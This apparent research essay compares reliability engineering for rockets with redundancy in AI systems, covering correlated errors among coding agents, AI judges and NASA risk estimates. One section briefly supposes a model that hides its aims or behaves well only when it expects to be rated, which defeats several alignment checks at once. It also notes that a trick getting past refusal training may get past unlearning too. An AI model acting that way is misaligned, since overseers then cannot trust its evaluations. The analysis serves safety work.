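Choosing different methods is much easier than finding methods with different weaknesses. Switching programming languages, for example, does not help a programmer who has forgotten a case in the geometry. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) write in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* that there is little experimental evidence for deliberate diversity. They also cite later work by Cai and colleagues, in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development process greatly reduced the number of shared failures.

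Knight and Leveson recommend learning from hardware designers, who build in diversity deliberately. These designers look for ways that redundant parts could fail together, then change the design to prevent those failures or make them less likely. This does not always work, and Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three redundant parts of a system.

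## Does redundancy work when the parts are AI models?

Knight and Leveson needed 27 students to get 27 versions of one program. AI coding agents, which write and test programs on their own, can now produce dozens of versions cheaply. This removes the main obstacle to N-version programming, the cost of paying several teams to write the same program. But the extra versions improve reliability only if the agents make different mistakes. The same condition applies when one model checks another's work, and when a developer relies on several safety methods at once.

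### The 1986 experiment with AI programmers

Ron and colleagues gave coding agents the specification the students had used, along with 15 worked examples. They ran 23 language models in five coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. That made 69 configurations, each asked for one program. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. Of the other 21 configurations, 12 never produced the required program, five wrote programs that crashed immediately, and four wrote programs that gave a wrong answer. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random cases.

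Individually, the programs were very good. Of the 48, 27 never failed, compared with 6 of 27 programs in 1986. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

One very bad program makes that 3.7-fold excess look mild next to the roughly tenfold excess in 1986. The program failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 combined, and it accounts for about three-quarters of the coincidences expected if the programs failed independently. Without it, the expected number would drop to about 30, while the observed number would still be at least 419.

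Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them if the points lie almost in a line. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

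Ron and colleagues blame weaknesses in the specification for most of the shared faults. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, where the specification allowed two ways of measuring an angle that give different answers after rounding. But the circle mistake looks more like the gaps in geometry knowledge that Knight and Leveson found in their students.

Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

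Voting among three programs cut failures threefold. If the programs had failed independently, each at the mean rate of 387 in a million, voting would have failed in about 3 × 0.000387² of cases, or 0.45 in a million, which is a reduction of more than 800-fold. In the beta-factor model, the threefold reduction corresponds to about a third of failures having a common cause.

Most of the groups without a failure could not have failed. In 10,296 groups, at least two of the three programs never failed, so the group could not lose a vote. Only 1,548 of the other 7,000 groups had no failures. The rest averaged 416 failures, about as many as a typical faulty program had alone. Voting therefore did almost nothing when two of the three programs shared a mistake.

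Redundancy did protect against very bad programs. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. That protection is valuable to a developer who cannot tell in advance which program is bad. However, the experiment covers only one specification and includes only one program from each configuration. The specification is also decades old, so some models' training data may include it or discussions of its pitfalls.

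### Voting, and pairs in which one success is enough

Two studies from July 2026 used more varied tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models attempt 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. A group counted as reliable on a problem only if the majority was right on every test.

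With five programs voting, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91. The researchers compared the gain from voting with the gain that the same programs would have achieved if they had failed independently. Groups of five achieved 44% of that gain, hardly more than the 43% for groups of three. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and mixing prompts made almost no difference.

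Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem about the layout of values on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. Most of them relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored where the values were. Voting can still help when the same fault makes different programs fail on different inputs, but a developer who sees 16 patterns may wrongly assume there are 16 unrelated faults.

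The other study, by Almeida and colleagues, measured pairs that fail only when both programs fail, as in a protection system where either program can order a shutdown. It compared programs written by 14 models with thousands that people had submitted to a contest website before language models were in common use. The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program, on two of the three tasks. The last column shows the figure expected if the two programs failed independently. For example, if each program fails once in 10,000 cases, an independent pair fails 10,000 times less often than a single program.

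| Task, and failure rate of a single program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one worked best in almost every comparison, and some of these pairs did better than they would have if their failures were independent. Human-written and AI-written programs often failed on different test cases. On the 3n+1 task, for example, human-written programs failed about 43% of the time on a large group of cases that programs from commercial models nearly always got right.

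On a third task, the commercial models failed often on 98 of the 99 test cases, while most human programs did well. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models broke a requirement such as the exact output format, so a second AI program would have helped little.

The two studies disagree about how much it helps to use different programming languages. Almeida and colleagues found that pairing an AI program in C++ with one in Java could reduce failures more than 44,000-fold at a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, over twice the reduction expected if the programs failed independently. They reached such low rates by discarding the less reliable programs, and they warn that a single remaining fault can then dominate the result. The smaller benefit that Nogueira and colleagues measured across 224 problems is a safer guide to an unfamiliar task.

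### Do different models give the same wrong answers?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, while choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

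Models from the same company, or built on the same design, more often gave the same wrong answers. But a Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A developer who picks models from different companies may therefore still end up with near-copies.

More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models when they compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers.

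Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so any measure of shared mistakes has to allow for accuracy. The usual correction is

*κ* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If they are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so *e* is 82%. If they are in fact right or wrong together on 91% of questions, *κ* is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement.

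Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and by using the probability that each model gives to every option. A model that puts 51% on an answer and another that puts 49% on it are almost alike, even if their final choices differ.

| Measure | What it corrects for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which two or more programs fail (Ron and colleagues) | How often each program fails | Some cases are harder for every program |
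| Share of the possible gain from voting (Nogueira and colleagues) | How often each program fails | Some tests are harder for every program |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | Agreement on right answers | Confidence, and wrong options that tempt every model |
| Adjusted agreement (Goel and colleagues) | Accuracy, different wrong answers and confidence | Wrong options that tempt every model |

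None of these corrections can adjust for errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong and two good models both give the right answer, they count as making the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors than of a weaker model's, so they could explain part of the trend towards more similar mistakes.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in code. The errors of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, perhaps because the stronger models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones had in common. But the study compared strong models with weak ones as well as with each other, and writing programs differs from choosing among fixed options. All three studies also used models that newer ones have surpassed. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the best current models share more of their mistakes than earlier ones did.

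### When the best model beats the vote

The three flight computers on a rocket are equally good, but AI models differ in quality, so a vote among them can do worse than the best model alone. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.905. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 276 questions correctly, while a vote among all 15 got 257 right, a score of 0.843.

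If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and failed independently, a majority vote would be right on more than 98% of questions. The actual vote scored much lower, which suggests that many of the models were wrong on the same questions. Nogueira and colleagues found the same problem in code, where no combination of models beat the best single one.

Adding two weaker models to a strong one and taking a majority vote reduces errors only if the weaker models correct the strong one more often than they wrongly outvote it. If the strong model errs on 2% of questions, each weaker model errs on 10%, and all the errors are independent, the vote errs on about 1.4%. But if the weaker models share half their errors, they wrongly outvote the strong model on about 5% of questions, and the vote does much worse than the strong model alone.

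A developer should therefore compare a vote with the best single model as well as with the average one. This assumes the developer knows which model is best at the task. If that is unclear, a vote may still be a reasonable way to avoid relying on the worst model.

### A builder and its checker

Voting is less common in AI development than having one model check another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%.

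A model judging another model's answers tends to accept a mistake it would have made itself. It also cannot recognise a right answer to a question it would have got wrong. This is why Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones.

Ghanem proposes a way to measure this problem for any builder and checker, which he calls the coincident-failure ratio:

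*ρ* = (share of the builder's outputs that are flawed and pass the checker) / (builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate on other flaws)

Testers plant the "other flaws" independently of the builder. The denominator is the share of flawed outputs that would get through if builder and checker failed independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. The checker is unusually bad at finding this builder's flaws if the ratio is above 1, and unusually good if it is below 1.

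Suppose an AI model writes 1,000 pieces of code, of which 100 have a flaw, and a company is choosing between two checkers.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws missed | 10% | 20% |
| Builder's flaws missed | 40% | 20% |
| Flawed pieces that get through | 40 | 20 |
| *ρ* | 4 | 1 |

Checker A scores better than Checker B on a test with planted flaws, but Checker B misses half as many of the flaws the builder actually makes. One possible reason is that Checker A is built on the same model as the builder and misses the same kinds of flaws.

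A good ratio doesn't guarantee a good checker. A checker that approved everything would miss all flaws of both kinds and still have a ratio of 1, so the company also needs to look at how many flaws get through. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, which would raise the ratio even if the two models had nothing in common. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of flaw and recalculating it whenever either model changes.

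He has not yet tried the measure on real systems. He makes the wider claim that models which build, defend and attack software will fail together if they have a common origin, but he acknowledges that this is still a hypothesis. The results on coding agents and AI judges make it plausible.

### Safety methods that fail together

Defence in depth faces the same difficulty. If every alignment technique had the same failure modes, which are conditions in which a technique may no longer provide safety, using more techniques would add no protection. In October 2025, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven failure modes to see how much the techniques' failure modes overlap.

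Suppose a developer uses three safety methods, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three methods fail together one time in a thousand. But if half of each method's failures occur because the model has learned to hide its aims, which defeats all three methods at once, all three fail together about one time in twenty.

Training a model on people's ratings and training it on another model's ratings can both fail in the same way, because a model that behaves well whenever it expects to be rated will get good marks from either. A guard that blocks every refund larger than the original payment does not depend on the model's aims. It will still fail if someone enters the wrong payment, but that failure is unrelated to whether the model is deceptive.

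Safeguards that look different can work in much the same way. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Other researchers proposed adding "unlearning", which is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Goel and colleagues cite later work which found that unlearning functions much like refusal training. If so, a trick that gets past one may well get past the other, and a developer who counts them as two separate layers is overestimating the protection.

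Researchers can run a program on a million cases and count its failures, but they have no comparable record of alignment techniques failing in highly capable systems. They mostly have to judge by argument how much the techniques' failures would overlap, and for some of the most serious failures, such as deception by a very capable model, they may have no examples to learn from.

### What can restore independence?

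Using models from different companies is the easiest step, but companies train on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem cites a study in which Tihanyi and colleagues examined about 331,000 C programs generated by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security weaknesses, and the models made broadly the same errors. Models may also share a base model or be trained on the outputs of the same larger model.

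Checks that do not use a learned model avoid this problem for the faults they cover. A sanitiser, for example, monitors a running program and reports when the program accesses memory it should not. It follows fixed rules, so it does not share a language model's biases about what correct code looks like. Another such check is a fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs and records the ones that make it crash.

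These tools detect only a narrow range of faults. A fuzzer that looks for crashes will not detect a program sending private data to the wrong person. A memory check cannot determine whether a junior employee should be able to approve a payment, because that depends on what the company wants.

Formal proof is stronger because it covers every input, including ones no tester would think of. Engineers write a specification of exactly what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the program meets it. They have done this for seL4, the central part of an operating system. Ghanem notes that the proof depends on the specification and on assumptions about the hardware, the code that starts the system, and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions.

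In the coding-agent experiment, a proof could have shown that the programs with the circle mistake broke the rules, but not which of the two ways of measuring an angle the people who wrote the specification intended. Someone responsible for the system has to decide that, and every later check depends on the decision.

People can also provide independence, since they learn differently than language models do. Almeida and colleagues' tests of paired human and AI programs support this, but the people in that study wrote whole programs without AI help. A reviewer who reads a model's answer first may be less independent. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to think it secure.

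Ghanem therefore wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. He cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI system's answers when they had to commit to their own first. He treats the effect on the coincident-failure ratio as a hypothesis that still needs a direct test.

Judging a case before seeing the machine's answer takes longer than approving that answer, so a company cannot ask it of people who face thousands of decisions a day. People, including experts, also stop looking carefully when a machine is nearly always right. Ghanem suggests planting known faults among the cases to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch. He also recommends comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is known to be wrong, because reviewers who never overrule a machine that makes mistakes are not really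 reviewing its work.

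## How do engineers show that a rocket is reliable enough?

When NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to fly astronauts to the International Space Station, it set the acceptable risk of losing a crew at 1 in 270 per mission. Losing a crew meant the death or permanent disability of anyone on board, according to SpaceNews. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* reports that the limit covered a whole 210-day mission, and that launch and re-entry could contribute at most 1 in 500. NASA determined that Boeing met the requirement in August 2019 and that SpaceX did in March 2020, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. At the time of each decision, Boeing's Starliner had never flown in space, and SpaceX's Crew Dragon had been to orbit once, without a crew. NASA and the companies had too few flights to measure the risk directly, so they estimated it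 from design rules, ground tests and calculation.

### Margins and tests

Engineers start by making parts stronger than they need to be. If they expect a bracket to carry at most 10 kilonewtons and build it to hold 14, its safety factor is 1.4. The extra strength allows for loads they did not foresee and for flaws in the metal.

Engineers also do a failure modes and effects analysis, going through the vehicle part by part and asking how each part could fail, what the failure would do to the rest of the vehicle and how serious that would be. A fuel valve, for example, can stick closed, stick open or leak. If it sticks closed, the engine won't start, which is harmless on the pad but not in flight. If it leaks, it may start a fire. Where one failure could destroy the vehicle, engineers change the design, add a spare or write down why they accept the risk. The method works less well for accidents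 that involve several parts, each behaving more or less as its designer expected.

Engineers use qualification tests to check the design. They build a part as they would for flight, then expose it to more heat, vibration or pressure than it should encounter in flight. They seldom fly that part, because the test may have used up much of its life. They also run milder acceptance tests on every copy that will fly, to find defects such as a bad weld or a missing seal without wearing the part out. The damaged sensor on Soyuz MS-10 was a fault in one copy, so a qualification test on another copy could not have revealed it. An acceptance test would have caught it only if the damage came before the test.

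The order of testing matters too. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger*. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* describes how makers of aircraft engines usually learn the limits of their materials, test bearings and other parts separately, and assemble a whole engine last, by which time they have found most of the serious mistakes at low cost. Engineers put the Shuttle's main engine together all at once, with little study of its parts beforehand. When cracks appeared in its turbine blades, they had to use complete engines to find out whether the cause was the metal, the oxygen, the shock of starting or vibration.

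Finally, engineers test the whole vehicle in conditions as close to flight as they can. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* (Williams, Ross and Nieberding) draws on more than fifty failures and other serious incidents in rockets, spacecraft and other large systems. It identifies insufficient testing of the integrated system as one of the major root causes of launch failures.

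Some flight conditions are hard to reproduce on the ground. In 2005, NASA's planners considered a new rocket that would start a Shuttle main engine in mid-flight, which nobody had ever done. Although the engine had a long and good record, the Exploration Systems Architecture Study's *Risk and Reliability* estimated that such a start would initially be only 70% reliable and would take five flights to reach about 99.8%.

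### A small fault tree

A probabilistic risk assessment combines test results, past failures and expert judgement into an estimate of the chance of disaster. Analysts often begin with a fault tree, a diagram with the disaster at the top and the events that could lead to it underneath. Adams, in *Reliability Allocation, Fault Tree Method*, gives a small example from NASA's Kennedy Space Center. In this example, the crew is lost if the vehicle cannot return safely and the escape system fails. The vehicle cannot return safely if the mission fails and the crew cannot then bring the whole vehicle back, which NASA calls an intact abort. The mission fails if either the main propulsion or another critical system fails.

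When two independent events must both happen, analysts multiply their probabilities. When either is enough, they use

*P*(A or B) = *P*(A) + *P*(B) − *P*(A) × *P*(B)

The subtraction avoids counting twice the flights on which both happen. The table applies these rules to invented figures.

| Event | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mission fails | Propulsion fails (1 in 100) or another critical system fails (1 in 100) | 0.0199 |
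| Vehicle doesn't return safely | Mission fails and the intact abort fails (1 in 4) | 0.0050 |
| Crew doesn't return safely | Vehicle doesn't return and the escape system fails (1 in 5) | 0.0010 |

If the escape system fails one time in five, the crew dies on about one flight in 1,000. But an explosion that ends the mission may also damage the escape system. If that makes the escape system fail half the time, the crew dies on about one flight in 400. NASA calculates abort effectiveness for its launch triggers, and that figure belongs at this point in the tree.

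NASA's model for Orion and the SLS links many such trees and accounts for timing (Bigler, 2018, *Modeling In-Space Aborts for NASA Human Exploration Missions*). An abort early in the engine burn that sends Orion towards the Moon differs from one later in the same burn, so the model uses the fault tree that fits the moment. It also discards combinations that place a single failure at two different moments. Engineers can use such a model to examine trade-offs. For example, the quickest way home exposes the crew to fewer meteoroid strikes and equipment failures, but the total risk is higher if it brings them down in rough seas far from any rescue ship.

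### Why flights alone can't prove it

Suppose a vehicle loses its crew with probability *p* on each flight. The chance of *n* flights without a loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. If that chance is only 5%, a clean record would be surprising, and we can say with 95% confidence that the true risk is lower than *p*. Setting e^(−*np*) to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so *n* flights without a loss support the claim that

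*p* < 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a risk below 1 in 270, NASA would need about 3 × 270 = 810 flights without losing a crew. A single loss would raise the number to about 1,280. The Shuttle made 135 flights in thirty years.

*NASA's Management of Its Commercial Crew Program*, an audit by NASA's inspector general, reports that Crew Dragon had flown 12 crewed missions to and from the International Space Station since its certification in 2020. Twelve clean flights rule out, at 95% confidence, only a failure risk above about 22% per flight. This doesn't suggest that Crew Dragon is anywhere near that dangerous, but engineers need evidence beyond its flight record to show that it is safe.

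Most of the evidence comes from testing parts, which engineers can run far more often than whole vehicles. When Feynman assessed the Shuttle's main engines, they had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights, equivalent to 500 missions for a single engine. They had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that running time. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise, or one per 500 engine missions. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management 1 in 100,000. Even Feynman's figure relied heavily on judgement, because nobody could be sure that every repair had fixed the true cause.

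### When the part is software

Software in an airliner has to meet a much higher reliability standard than a rocket. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, uses the example of a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Running a single copy for that many hours would take more than a million years, and dividing the hours among 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

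Butler and Finelli tried to predict the reliability of a finished program from the rate at which it improved. The program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target once its programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports similar diminishing returns from testing a military-style command and control system. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent errors first, so the remaining faults cause errors only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an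 error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much trust a clean test deserves. If testers know nothing about a program beforehand and it runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A thousand hours without failure therefore imply a 50% chance of another thousand, and about a 9% chance of another ten thousand. Someone with good prior reasons to trust the program could claim more, but the claim would depend mainly on those reasons. A company's reputation helps less than one might expect. If its methods have succeeded on ten projects out of ten, and we knew nothing else about them beforehand, they have an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next.

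Safety factors don't solve the problem for software either. They work for a bracket because metal responds smoothly to load, so a bracket that holds 14 kilonewtons will also hold 10. Software can handle one number correctly and fail at the next, as the Ariane 5 software did when a value passed 32,767. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails on particular combinations of events, so testers often have no single stress they can increase to create a margin.

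Despite these results, testing can still show that software meets a modest target. Suppose NASA allowed a rocket's flight software one failure in 10,000 flights. By the rule of three, 30,000 simulated flights without a failure would support that figure, and computers could run that many. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, after faster computers had made such testing easier. They wrote that the main doubts then concern the test equipment and the method of deciding whether each answer is right. For example, the faulty Ariane 5 software could have passed any number of simulated flights if the simulator reproduced only Ariane 4's trajectory.

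### What NASA believed about the Shuttle

Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Both groups had the record of earlier rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which roughly doubled the risk of a booster failure. NASA officials objected that the record came from uncrewed rockets, and that the probability of success on a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close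 to 1 or that it ought to be.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. On several flights hot gas had eroded the rings or leaked past them, which the designers had never intended. On one flight the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor even though it is still standing, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

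NASA also had a formula for predicting the erosion. The formula was a curve fitted to data that differed from it by up to a factor of two in either direction, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. Nobody understood why some joints eroded and others did not.

The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because of the cold. NASA's managers pushed back until Thiokol's management agreed to the launch, according to *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer. The cold stiffened both the primary O-ring in a booster joint and the secondary O-ring that was there as a backup. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* notes that hot gas burned through both.

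Standards for the main engines had slipped in a similar way. NASA's original rule seems to have required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. For the turbine blades, engineers eventually set the limit at 1,375 seconds, adjusted to full power, the earliest running time at which they had found a crack. They defended this as conservative because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and half of that is 1,900. Two other turbines that ran for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them. Engineers had an argument for each relaxation, but after several of them, little of the twofold margin remained.

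*The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a paper in NASA's archive, argues that early risk estimates for Apollo in the 1960s were so alarming that NASA stopped making them, to avoid worrying the public, and then designed an unnecessarily risky Shuttle without them. Contractors did produce some estimates for the Shuttle before the Challenger accident. The table gives these and later estimates, as listed in Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. The figure for 1986 comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

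| Year | Estimated risk of losing the crew or vehicle, per flight | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | More use of failure data |
| 1986, after *Challenger* | 1 in 78 | Study by an outside company |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | First risk assessment by NASA's own staff, covering part of the vehicle |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar, but without combining the elements |
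| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full risk assessments after the loss of *Columbia* |

The Shuttle program lost two of its 135 flights, or one in 67.5. The early flights were probably much more dangerous than that average. In 2011 NASA's analysts applied the final risk model, which included everything learned from both accidents, to the Shuttle as it had been at each stage. collectSPACE reports that they put the risk of loss at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was *Challenger*'s last. Benjamin and colleagues put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12.

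If the 1-in-9 and 1-in-10 figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before the accident without a loss. Either NASA was lucky or the figures are somewhat too high. Both figures are still much closer to the engineers' 1 in 100 than to the managers' 1 in 100,000.

A long run of successful flights did not make the Shuttle safer. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mostly after accidents showed engineers what to fix. The risk also rose at times. NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank in order to comply with a regulation. More pieces of foam then struck the orbiter, and Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the total risk rose by about 80%. In 2003, *Columbia* broke up on re-entry after foam punctured its wing.

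Benjamin and colleagues think a careful risk assessment before *Challenger* would have given a figure about five times too low. Engineers knew that cold could stiffen the booster's O-rings and that foam could hit the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers. Fault trees work well when a broken part affects others through known connections, but badly when a booster seal burns a hole in a fuel tank or foam damages a wing. No designer meant those parts to affect each other. New rockets also generally fail more often than their later record suggests. Across 19 launch systems introduced since the 1950s, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% over the long run.

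Benjamin and colleagues therefore want NASA to add a margin to calculated risks, as it already does for cost and weight. If the assessments for Starliner and Crew Dragon underestimated the risk by as much as Benjamin and colleagues think an early Shuttle assessment would have, a calculated risk of 1 in 270 would mean an actual risk of 1 in 54. Newer vehicles may need a smaller correction, especially one with an abort system that works throughout the ascent, but they haven't flown often enough for anyone to know how small.

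### The Crew Dragon explosion of 2019

Crew Dragon's abort system also had a hidden fault. In March 2019 an uncrewed Crew Dragon docked with the International Space Station and returned safely. On 20 April SpaceX put the same capsule on a test stand at Cape Canaveral to fire its abort engines. The capsule exploded about a tenth of a second before the engines should have lit. The blast destroyed it but hurt nobody.

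SpaceX and NASA investigated together, and SpaceX published its preliminary findings that July. The abort engines burn their fuel with nitrogen tetroxide, a liquid that supplies oxygen, and high-pressure helium forces both liquids into the engines. While the capsule was being prepared, some nitrogen tetroxide had leaked through a faulty component into the helium pipes. When the system was pressurized, the helium drove this liquid into a check valve, which is meant to let fluid flow only one way. The valve broke, and its titanium caught fire and set off the explosion. Spacecraft builders had used titanium with nitrogen tetroxide for decades, and SpaceX had not expected it to burn like this. Its engineers confirmed the reaction in tests in Texas.

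SpaceX replaced the check valves with burst discs, which seal a pipe completely until high pressure breaks them. This stopped liquid from leaking back into the helium pipes before an abort. The modified system worked in a ground firing in November 2019 and again in an abort test during a launch in January 2020.

It took a test of the complete system, with nobody on board, to reveal the danger. An analyst working through the parts would probably have listed a leaking valve, but could not have given a probability to a reaction that nobody expected. The successful trip to the Station did not reveal the danger either, because the abort engines never had to fire.

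### Fly, fail and fix, or work the first time

SpaceX relies on such discoveries to develop Starship. It flies early versions, expects to lose many of them and changes the design after each failure. Two Starships in a row exploded in flight in 2025, scattering wreckage over the Atlantic. The third version first flew on 22 May 2026. KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026) reports that the upper stage, which SpaceX calls the ship, reached the Indian Ocean as planned despite engine trouble, then toppled over and burned. On the next flight, in July, only five of the 13 engines needed to slow the booster relit, according to Sibnet's *SpaceX провела испытательный полет корабля Starship*, but the ship came down intact.

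Starship reached a stable orbit for the first time on 28 September. On its 15th flight, launched on 13 November, it released 26 satellites and circled the Earth 14 times. The launch tower's arms then caught the returning ship for the first time, but the booster exploded over the Gulf of Mexico. Infostart's *Történelmet írt a SpaceX, épségben visszatért a Starship* (2026) attributes the explosion to a guidance fault. The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026) gives SpaceX's preliminary account, in which a low-fuel signal ended the booster's return burn early and the guidance system steered it away from the tower. SpaceX had caught three boosters on earlier flights, and the one it caught in January 2025 flew again that May.

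This is fast progress, but it is weak evidence of reliability. The third version's ship has now completed four flights in a row without breaking up before its planned end. Four successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 53%. Each redesign also makes earlier flights a poorer guide to the next one. The approach suits a company that can afford to lose vehicles, can build replacements quickly and can collect enough data from each loss to find the cause. It also requires ships with no one aboard and somewhere safe for the debris to fall. Before anyone rides on Starship, SpaceX will have to change the design less often and accumulate more flights.

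The builders of a space probe, like Steven Byrnes's former colleagues, get only one try, so they look for failures on the ground, using spare parts, heat chambers and simulations. This only works if they test what will fly. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a US military communications satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a zero instead of a one in the exponent of a number in the upper stage's software. Williams and colleagues explain that the software tests had used default values instead of the ones loaded for the flight. Staff at the launch site had noticed something odd in the data but did not investigate it properly.

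In 2005, NASA planners estimated that a new methane-burning engine, which crews would rely on to leave the Moon, would start with a reliability of 80% and take 19 flights to level off at 99.7%. They proposed flying it first on trips to the Space Station, so that most of its early failures would happen near Earth.

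## Why are AI failures harder to predict than rocket failures?

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes explains why his former colleagues had good reason to expect their space-probe sensor to work the first time. Engineers on such projects know exactly what the device has to do and what heat, radiation and vibration it will meet. They also have models that predict the whole device's performance from the tolerances of its components, allowing for the chance that a component fails.

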